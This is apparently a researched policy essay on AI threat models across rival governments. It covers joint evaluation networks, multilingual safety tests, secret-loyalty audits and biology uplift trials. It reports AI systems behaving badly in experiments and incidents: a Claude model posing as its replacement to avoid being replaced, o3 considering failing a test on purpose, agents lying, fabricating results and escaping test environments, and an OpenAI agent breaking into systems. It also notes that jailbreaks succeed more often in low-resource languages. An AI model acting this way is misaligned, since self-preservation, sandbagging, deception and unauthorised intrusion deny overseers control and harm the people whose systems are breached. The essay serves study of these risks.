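| Loss of control | An AI system, or a person who directs one to escape control | Whether it is plausible at all |
| Effects on jobs | No adversary | How many jobs AI will replace |
| Loss of human autonomy | No adversary; people may rely on AI too much | Whether the effects last |

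The chapter on cyberattacks refers to groups associated with "nation-states" but doesn't name the states. This makes the text easier for rival countries to accept, but less useful to a ministry that has to decide whose hackers to prepare for.

Biological weapons come closest to a danger that every government would recognise. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In another, researchers used AI to generate a virus's whole genome, although the virus infects only bacteria. One survey found that 23% of the best-performing specialised biological tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

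Much of the defence against a pandemic also works whoever the attacker is. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and health agencies can look for new diseases, without agreeing on who might start an outbreak. In an uplift study, by contrast, the researchers have to choose participants who stand in for a particular attacker.

Experts disagree widely about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a tendency to use those abilities against human wishes. Someone would also have to deploy them where they could do great damage, for example with access to a power grid or cloud computing. Some experts think that AI will never have these abilities or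 that monitoring would catch the problem in time, while others consider human extinction plausible.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a longer list of harms, which also included bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues dropped these to focus on frontier AI risks, where the evidence is least certain, and to complement a new UN scientific panel. That is a sensible division of labour, but it removed several subjects on which governments have different interests. For example, a country with large publishers and one with large AI companies may never agree about copyright. Some of the apparent agreement about threats therefore comes from the choice of subjects.

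The evidence for the remaining risks has grown. In 2025, some experts thought severe dangers were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within a few years. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that frontier models were now showing early signs of deception and cheating.

Evidence is thin for much of the world, however, and Bengio and colleagues call for more research on how common the risks are in different regions, especially Asia, Africa and Latin America. Data on AI use by occupation is scarce, particularly outside the United States, and benchmarks lean heavily towards English. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Prompts in languages that were rare in the training data can sometimes get past safeguards,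 so two countries could face the same danger from the same model with different levels of protection.

### What the International Network tests together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tries to develop common tests. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

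The new name leaves out "safety", which fits what the members have agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus, nearly all about method. For example, evaluators should make their results repeatable, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. But the members have not settled whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Their consensus on method therefore doesn't require them to agree on who poses a threat.

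The Network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to improve the tests themselves. In the first, a pilot, members ran one model through two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese company), and compared how differences in method affected the results. NIST published the lessons for future exercises rather than a verdict on the model. These differences matter because if testers in Kenya and Japan find different refusal rates, they need to know whether the difference comes from the model or from the way they ran the test.

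The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. Grading is especially difficult in such tests. An AI grader that reads Swahili poorly, for example, may approve a harmful answer in Swahili. Singapore's institute has since discussed how to combine fixed rules, AI graders and human graders, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

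The third exercise concerned AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. These subjects suit a joint test because every member faces fraud and theft and can study them without naming a hostile state.

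The United States seems to have participated less in the later exercises. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the Network except the United States as a participant in the second exercise, and UK AISI lists the same members for the third. China has a nominee on the *International AI Safety Report*'s panel, but the United States does not, and China is not a member of the Network. So neither body has representatives from both of the countries that build the most powerful models.

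### Deception in Chinese and American models

Rival countries should find it easiest to agree on a threat model when the adversary is the AI system itself, since it is on neither side. Most of the early evidence of this threat came from American models. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told a Claude model to defend its goal at all costs and then showed it messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. When someone posing as management asked where the new model had gone, Claude pretended to be the new model. In another experiment, researchers told OpenAI's o3 that a high score could lead them to remove some of its abilities. In its written reasoning, o3 considered whether the task was a test and whether to fail on purpose.

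In September 2026 Reuters reported similar behaviour in agents that run on Chinese models, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). Reporters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against their limits. In March, researchers from three universities and China's 360 AI Security Lab had agents compete for a simulated business contract. Agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities to win, and escalated the deception when told to try again. In a separate test, agents hid their failure at a task by simulating results and fabricating files.

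Training explains these behaviours better than national policy does. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which a model can acquire the wrong goal, and both could happen in any country. The first is that developers reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human graders that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. The second is that a model learns the wrong goal from good examples. One agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept going to the old place.

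The Reuters review is evidence that Chinese and American models can fail in the same ways, but not that they do so equally often. The reporters collected cases of misbehaviour, so their count doesn't show how often agents behaved well. Researchers also designed many of the experiments to expose failures. If Chinese companies distilled American models, as US agencies allege, some of the resulting models may have acquired the misbehaviour that way. That would make the resemblance less striking, but the Chinese companies would still have to deal with the misbehaviour.

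The two countries also differ in what has happened outside the laboratory. Reuters found no evidence that an agent using a Chinese model had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. In the United States, an OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, and in September Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. These incidents made part of the *International AI Safety Report* out of date. The report, which used evidence from before December 2025, described no known case of an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. The Australian case is a particularly good example of a shared threat because the victim was the government of an American ally.

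Chinese developers may be a little behind American ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the Chinese cases showed "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Chinese developers might need to make further advances before they encountered such incidents. According to an unnamed diplomat, officials at China's internet regulator put Moonshot's Kimi K3 three to six months behind the leading American models. If the officials are right, Chinese developers have had only a few months to learn from American accidents.

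Chinese regulators have begun to describe the danger in similar terms. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy director of a cybersecurity bureau at the regulator, said recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". Wang didn't say which country's companies were involved. When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in Washington later that month, Xi said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", but this statement commits neither country to a test.

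### Attackers, acceptable risk and secrecy

Governments that fear the same harm can still disagree about who is likely to cause it, as Britain and China did when Britain warned of Chinese hacking with AI. This makes cyberattack the hardest of the shared dangers to agree on. A government has little to gain from a pandemic it can't aim, but many governments run hacking operations and want better tools. They may want to prevent a self-spreading attack while keeping the skills that make one possible. These skills also help defenders find and repair flaws, so even a government with no hackers would hesitate to ban them. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that allies can measure these skills together, but it didn't require either country to reach an understanding with China.

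People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues say that the level people will accept may vary by region, and that nobody has an established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Even people who fear the same danger can set very different limits. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate any model whose training used more than a certain number of calculations, but the thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, so every proposal would cover them. The strictest would also cover models trained with a hundred-thousandth as much computation, which would affect many more countries and companies.

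Researchers in this debate also disagree about whether governments should have to show that a model is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a halt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety instead. Suppose a model answers expert questions about viruses, but nobody has run a laboratory trial. Two countries could accept these results and make opposite decisions, because a government would have too little evidence to stop the developer by Righetti's standard, while the developer would have too little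 evidence to continue by Miotti and Wasil's.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes would audit the most powerful models and could pause their development if the risk was unacceptable. The existing Network falls well short of this because it develops methods rather than enforcing limits, and one of the two leading AI powers is not a member. The science is also an obstacle. UK AISI has said that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe, so an inspector who halted a rival country's project based on today's tests would have trouble defending the decision.

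Even if governments agreed on the attacker and the limit, they would still have to decide who could see the results, which the Network's members call an open question. According to UK AISI, Canada's safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking and what testers learn about jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues warn that studying how AI helps people develop weapons could inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and that data on how states use AI is often classified. Allies can share such results privately, but if rivals shared a detailed report on how a model carries out an attack, it would be most useful to the government its authors fear.

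Reports of AI systems deceiving or escaping their operators should be easier to share. An account of how an agent got out of a test and how long the company took to notice would help a rival prevent the same accident without teaching it much about weapons. But it would embarrass the company and might reveal weaknesses in its monitoring. Companies would also have to disclose these incidents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because such incidents might not become public.

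## The critics' view: people, languages and powerful actors left out

Companies and governments wrote nearly all the threat models described so far, or chose the experts who did, and a treaty between rivals would not change that. Some critics think these threat models set a weaker safety standard than engineers require for a power station. Others say they leave out people who are in danger from someone at home, or who speak a language few testers know. The most suspicious critics want the companies and governments to be listed as possible adversaries too.

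### Safety thresholds that nobody voted on

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China has weakened safety standards for AI in defence. American engineers developed their methods for judging nuclear risks during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West don't accept a race as an excuse for dropping them.

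Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civil nuclear power, argued that engineers can estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would hurt, but that how much of that risk people should have to bear is a political question. Starr thought leaving that question to technical experts was a mark of autocracy. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk people already accept.

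Engineers now use "societal risk" to mean the chance of an accident that kills many people, and "individual risk" to mean one person's chance of dying in a given year. Starr observed that autocracies and armed forces tend to use the societal measure, whereas democracies use both. Most company thresholds resemble the societal measure. A product that endangered only a few hundred people would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, however high the risk to each of them.

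Once a society has settled on an acceptable risk, engineers can turn it into a required failure rate. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a four-level scale for protective systems. A system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. The 5% failure rate that China's standard allows public chatbots would put refusal at the lowest level if it were a protective system in a chemical plant. Even this comparison understates the risk, because a user can try repeatedly. Twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time at a 5% failure rate, but only 0.2% of the time at 0.01%.

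Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies of borrowing engineers' terms and changing their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Somebody has to set the required level of safety beforehand. In aviation, a regulator certifies a particular design, rather than aircraft in general, against requirements for its intended use. Google DeepMind's framework instead used the safety case to help set the required level of safety, which left the developer to decide how safe its own model had to be.

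The two researchers see the same confusion in military projects. The US Defense Department's Task Force Lima evaluated the general capabilities of AI models, and its work ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation, although the Navy's chief information officer had called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases". In Gaza, Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages when identifying targets, despite evidence that such models were unreliable in Arabic. Tests in English would not have shown the danger to people whose words the models transcribed or translated incorrectly.

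A defender of current practice can reply that failure rates are better suited to equipment such as valves than to attackers. Engineers have decades of records on how often valves stick, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, and attackers deliberately look for weak points. Khlaaf and Myers West also went too far when they dismissed worries about dangerous capabilities as speculative, since an OpenAI model has now broken into Hugging Face. Their complaint about thresholds still holds, because the public has more reason to want a say in how much risk is acceptable when models are more dangerous. They concede that agreeing on thresholds could take years or decades. In the meantime, the most useful part of their proposal is the demand that armed forces hold AI to the standards they already apply to other equipment.

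### An adversary who has the password

Many security measures assume that whoever enters the right password is the rightful user. In an abusive relationship, the adversary may know the password, own the phone or have set up the account. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) cites a 2019 paper by Julia Slupska, who pointed out that domestic abuse was conspicuously absent from general security threat models. Slupska wanted victims to have the kind of protection organisations build against insiders.

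AI agents make the omission more serious. Suppose a couple share an assistant that can read their mail and calendars, and the abusive partner asks it where the other goes on Tuesday afternoons. The abuser doesn't need a jailbreak or hidden instructions. *Owner-Harm* treats the agent's owner as the victim, but here the owner may be the abuser. The uplift is also different, because the abuser could already open every message and lacked only the time to read five years of them, which an agent can do in minutes.

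A test for this adversary could give an agent a simulated household account and count how often it tells one person about the other's movements or plans to leave. The pass mark would be hard to set because someone caring for a parent with dementia might have a good reason to make the same request.

Researchers won't think of all such cases on their own, so some ask the people at risk. Slupska and colleagues described one way to do this, participatory threat modelling, in a 2021 paper. Researchers typically hold workshops where participants identify the threats they face, how they protect themselves now and what protection they want. Slupska and other colleagues used the method with migrant domestic workers in 2022. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026) applies it to young Chinese women living alone and bases its recommendations on the participants'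 advice.

The researchers who worked with the Chinese women acknowledge that asking people to think about threats can prompt them to see more of them. A few workshops also can't measure how common a threat is, but they can supply scenarios that a company would otherwise miss. Testers can then run those scenarios on any model.

### Tests in languages that few testers speak

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety test with about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, and each has an English version. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded 2,500 responses from each of ten models, and people checked a sample of the grades. The table gives results for six of the ten models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

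| Model | Safety in African languages | Safety in English | Difference | Language quality in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

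People who depend on small models, which run on cheap hardware, may still face the problem even if ordinary progress solves it for the best models. The best model has almost closed the gap, but Azime and colleagues note that computing power is scarce across much of Africa.

The last column points to a way that tests can overstate safety. A model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with garbled Wolof has not helped the bomber, so a test that counts only harmful answers would count the answer as safe. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and found it often. The model might give an equally garbled answer to someone asking about a sick child. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports the same problem in Yoruba, which most of the models tested understood so poorly that attacks seemed to fail. Even so, for most models,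 attacks succeeded more often in the Nigerian languages than in English. The largest increase was 23 percentage points, for GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba. These are old models, but a broader review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), also found that safeguards failed against jailbreaks more than seven times as often in languages with little digital text as in well-supported ones.

Azime and colleagues tested filters, which are separate models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. In African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful prompts through, while other filters tended to flag harmless ones, which would deny people ordinary help. Training on *AfriGuard*'s examples raised the small model Tiny Aya Earth's score for telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%.

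Local people only partly decided what *AfriGuard* counts as harm. The researchers drew its ten categories of harm from an existing benchmark, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the work of two experts on AI governance in Africa. The American model Grok 3 then wrote the scenarios and prompts in English, partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects. Three native speakers per language judged whether each scenario was realistic and each prompt safe, and reviewers corrected the machine translations. The native speakers could reject a bad scenario, but they had less opportunity to add a threat that Grok had missed.

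*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten countries and collected 12,150 responses from 27 local models to jailbreak prompts. Two native speakers per country worked independently, and their rankings determined which material was included. Every annotator had lived in the country for at least 15 years, but each also had a degree and expertise in a field such as law or computer science. Such a panel knows the country well but is unlikely to include a migrant domestic worker.

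Graders might also disagree about what is harmful, and a machine grader might side with one group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) offers some reassurance. Across four datasets and three models, the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with human raters was how much those raters disagreed among themselves, rather than their demographic group.

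That finding doesn't settle the matter, because disagreement among raters can itself follow group lines. Suppose 80 raters from a majority all call a message harmless, and 20 from a minority all recognise it as a threat. The message looks ambiguous in the totals, and a majority vote labels it safe. Testers could detect this by publishing each group's ratings separately. The study also concerns how models label texts, so a government can't learn from it whether raters in Kenya and Japan would give the same chatbot answer the same safety score. The International Network's multilingual exercise also had to deal with machine graders, but its members could more easily adjust a grader's language skills than decide whose judgment of harm should prevail.

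### The home government and the developer as suspects

A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers and officials to obey, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. AI could remove that check. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a post accompanying a research paper of the same name, summarises three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identified in 2025: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup.

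Evaluators need different evidence for each of these factors. To test for an openly loyal workforce, they could have the head of a simulated agency give an AI system unlawful orders, such as compiling files on opposition candidates, and count how often it refuses. Exclusive access depends on contracts and permissions, so an auditor would need to check who can use which model. Secret loyalties are harder to investigate because the model may behave normally almost all the time.

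*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range of loyalties, from those that would produce one set action in response to a narrow trigger to those where the model would use its own judgment about when and how to help the actor.

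The best-known case in a released model appears to have been accidental. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. The case is weak evidence that anyone plants loyalties deliberately, but it shows that a model can favour its maker's owner without anyone telling its users.

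A test of auditing methods would measure how often auditors find a loyalty researchers have planted, and how often they wrongly report one in a clean model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such tests, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model never exposed its loyalty unless they already knew whom it favoured, and seldom did even then. Inspecting the training data worked better. A ministry that can only question a model can therefore learn very little from an audit that finds nothing.

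Lists of possible attackers tend to leave out the people with the best opportunity. *AI Integrity* (2026) names nation states, insiders, misaligned AI and terrorists. It says a state that gets caught would face diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions, so it evidently means a foreign state. It describes insiders as having only their individual access and facing prosecution. Neither description fits a chief executive, or a home government that controls the prosecutors. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* puts company leaders and states at the top of its list. Senior executives have direct access to training systems, can bypass monitoring and will be among the last people AI replaces. Anthropic recommends guarding against the chief executive, which is unusual among company policies.

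The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a related conflict of interest in Washington. CAISI, the NSA and the agencies' own red teams have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or a developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or another senior official in the executive branch, because they all belong to that branch. Developers also depend on it for contracts, chip export licences and antitrust decisions. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. As with the neutrality rule, companies might try to please officials without being ordered to.

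The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, to test the models the government uses and report to Congress. It says every body now in a position to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. This overlooks UK AISI and the outside organisations working at OpenAI, although those evaluators need the companies' cooperation. Congress also has party interests, and a majority might prefer not to investigate a president it supports. The proposal would still be an improvement, because two evaluators who answer to different people are less likely to ignore the same loyalty.

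### A supplier that can cut off access

In most countries, the strongest models come from a foreign supplier, whose government may decide who can use them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States and that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department can withdraw access again.

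The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a foreign customer could not have known that at the start. Buyers can at least test how vulnerable they are by switching a model off for a day and measuring how long staff take to restore the service with another. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a tax office loses $200,000 for each day without its model and expects a 5% chance of a 19-day interruption every year. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 19 × $200,000, or $190,000 a year. A backup model that staff could bring into use within two days would reduce the expected loss to $20,000 a year, so the backup would be worth up to $170,000 a year.

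Washington may also make access depend on a country's other alliances. In August 2026 a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft says they cannot belong both to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chips, minerals and AI, and to initiatives with conflicting expectations: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It doesn't name China, which had launched a rival organisation in July. Reuters could not establish when officials planned to send the letter or whether they would change it first.

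The best argument for the plan is that coalition members share investment projects and coordinate export controls, which is hard to do with a country that is helping a rival build a competing system. An American official told Reuters that such a country could not credibly present itself as a trusted partner. The government also has a security reason to limit access to models that can help with cyberattacks, although nationality is a crude guide to who is a hacker.

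Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, it joined because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer doubted that countries should bet on President Trump's policies when those policies might not last.

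Attempts to reduce dependence on China could also backfire. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, predicted that the order against Anthropic would make many countries somewhat more likely to prefer Chinese open-weight models. But China has drafted export controls of its own, so switching to a Chinese supplier might only change which government can cut off access.

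A country could try to build its own AI infrastructure instead. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, called that approach "backward and counterproductive", and few countries could match the leading developers. But a country that only wants to keep essential services running just needs a model that is good enough and that nobody else can switch off.

### Catastrophes first, other regulators and an endless list

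The companies' argument that catastrophes deserve priority is also a reasonable reply to these critics. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. If testing could reduce that chance appreciably, spending on it might save more lives than spending to prevent almost any local harm.

However, this argument doesn't rebut all of the criticisms. A coup in a powerful country would also be a catastrophe, and might be impossible to reverse. Weak safeguards in Yoruba also endanger people who don't speak it, because anyone with translation software can put a question about weapons into Yoruba. A company that cared only about pandemics would still have reason to close the language gap, at least in models that know the language well enough to give useful answers. The argument is stronger against testing for household abuse,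 where each incident harms few people. But simulating a shared account would cost far less than a laboratory trial, so a company could afford both.

Local harms often have other regulators. Police investigate stalking, and privacy authorities can fine a company that leaks messages. But they usually act after someone has been harmed, without having examined the model before its release. A small country's regulator also has little power over a developer abroad, and if the adversary is the home government, the regulator may work for that government.

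The last objection is that no one can test every threat to every person in more than 7,000 languages. Cost does limit testing, which is why Azime and colleagues graded the responses of only ten models. Khlaaf and Myers West agree that nobody can assess "general" safety, so they propose testing a system for a particular use. A clinic that wants a model to book appointments in Hausa can list the likely adversaries and failures on a page.

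Developers of general-purpose models can't narrow the list that way, so they need an order of priority. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels to identify the best candidates for safety benchmarks. The levels depend on how much training text exists, whether major AI systems include the language and how well models perform in it. This puts the languages easiest to test first, but it could leave the speakers most likely to receive garbled advice until last. A developer could correct for that by also considering how many people already use its model in each language.

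Few people can alter a leading model's training without anyone stopping them, so auditors looking for secret loyalties could start with the developer's executives and the governments best placed to pressure or infiltrate the company.

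## Does the result change when the attacker changes?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how much models help different attackers, with different kinds of access and against different targets. The results vary so much that a single "dangerous capability" score means little unless the tester specifies who would use the model and against what.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

The companies' thresholds for biological weapons begin with novices, so the most direct evidence about those thresholds comes from trials that measure how much models help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one such trial, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with access to language models or a group with only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.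 Participants attempted five tasks that together model a standard workflow in virus research.

About 5.2% of the group with models (roughly four people) completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of the group without (roughly five). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, and the researchers estimated from the pooled data that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made novices less successful or more than twice as successful.

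With so few completions, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. If models had raised the rate from 6.6% to 13%, the researchers could have expected about ten completions against five, which is still too few to rule out chance. A company could fairly cite the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but not as evidence that the models made no difference.

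Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (a body set up by AI companies), each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan before they unblinded the results, which gave them little opportunity to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

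Models made a much larger difference on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had ordinary internet access, on short-answer questions and coding tasks. The odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 4.16 times as high with a model, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as many right answers. Starting from 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to an accuracy of about 12% and 27%.

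The average combines very different results across tasks. On one coding task, novices with a model scored 0.778 on average and those without scored 0.167. On a test of long written answers about virology, novices with a model scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a gap small enough to be chance. A company that ran only one of these tests would have reported either a huge uplift or none, depending on which it chose.

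The two trials' results probably differ partly because a model can supply almost all of the answer to a computer task, while in a laboratory somebody still has to do the work by hand and notice when it has gone wrong. The participants, models and time limits also differed, so the contrast doesn't cleanly measure how much practical skill matters. But it does suggest that the laboratory trial is closer to a lone novice who has to do everything, while the computer-based trial is closer to a group that has people with laboratory skills but needs someone to do the planning and analysis.

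Even the laboratory novices were unusual attackers. They had a working biosafety laboratory and eight weeks with nobody trying to catch them, which a lone terrorist might not have. But a terrorist might be more determined than a volunteer and keep trying for longer than 156 hours.

### What the trials leave open about experts

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to a model often brought novices close to or above the accuracy of human experts. This is evidence that a model can partly replace expertise, but it doesn't show how much a model would help an expert. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to work with or without a model.

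The two questions can have very different answers even if a model is equally good at helping everyone. Suppose a model multiplies anyone's odds of success by 4.16. Someone with a 5% chance of success without the model would have about an 18% chance with it, a gain of 13 percentage points. Someone who starts at 50% would reach 81%, a gain of 31 points, and someone who starts at 95% would reach nearly 99%, a gain of less than four points. On these assumptions, people of middling skill gain most, and a trial of complete beginners would understate how much a model helps a biology graduate.

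The last case also shows why researchers can't give experts the same questions as novices. An expert who already answers 95% of them correctly has almost no room to improve, so the trial would measure little uplift however useful the model was. A fair trial would need problems that experts usually fail, which are harder to write and grade, and more dangerous to publish. Companies that set thresholds for expert attackers therefore have to rely more on indirect evidence, such as how well the model answers expert questions on its own.

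### How to specify the actor

The US government is now drafting guidance on trials like these. NIST announced the first public draft, Special Publication 2400-801, on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for AI.) The draft comes from CAISSI, whose predecessor had already advised developers to profile each likely attacker before training a model.

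The biology trials show what such a profile needs. Both sets of researchers called their participants novices, but the word covers a person with a laboratory and eight weeks as well as a person with a laptop and a list of questions. To make an uplift result usable, the evaluator should state the participants' training, the time and equipment they had, and what the comparison group could use. The evaluator should also state which version of the model participants used and whether its safeguards were on. Without the last detail, a reader can't tell whether participants did badly because the model lacked the information or because it refused to provide it.

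Those conditions are also hard to keep steady. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and found methodological problems at every stage, from design onwards. They document solutions including standard task libraries and versioned infrastructure, meaning a fixed record of the exact systems in use. If one team tested novices and another tested graduates on the same tasks, they could attribute more of the difference in results to skill. Versioning matters because a supplier can update a hosted model halfway through an eight-week trial, so participants who start late use a different assistant.

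Neither solution makes a trial faster. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, and models have improved greatly since then. Its finding about novices therefore describes what one generation of models could do, and a developer would need a new trial to support a similar claim about current models.

### The same model on a website and on the attacker's own machine

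A customer who uses a model through a public service has to get past the company's safeguards. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, so two customers who type the same words may get different answers. Evaluators who test with a new account in good standing measure what a careful attacker with no record could obtain.

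A low score in a test run through the public service might mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill and the safeguards worked. Both explanations are equally reassuring about a customer, but only the first is reassuring about someone who has the weights, such as a thief, because they can train the refusals away.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators must be at least as good as attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. Access to a version without safety training helps, but evaluators also need good tools to use with it.

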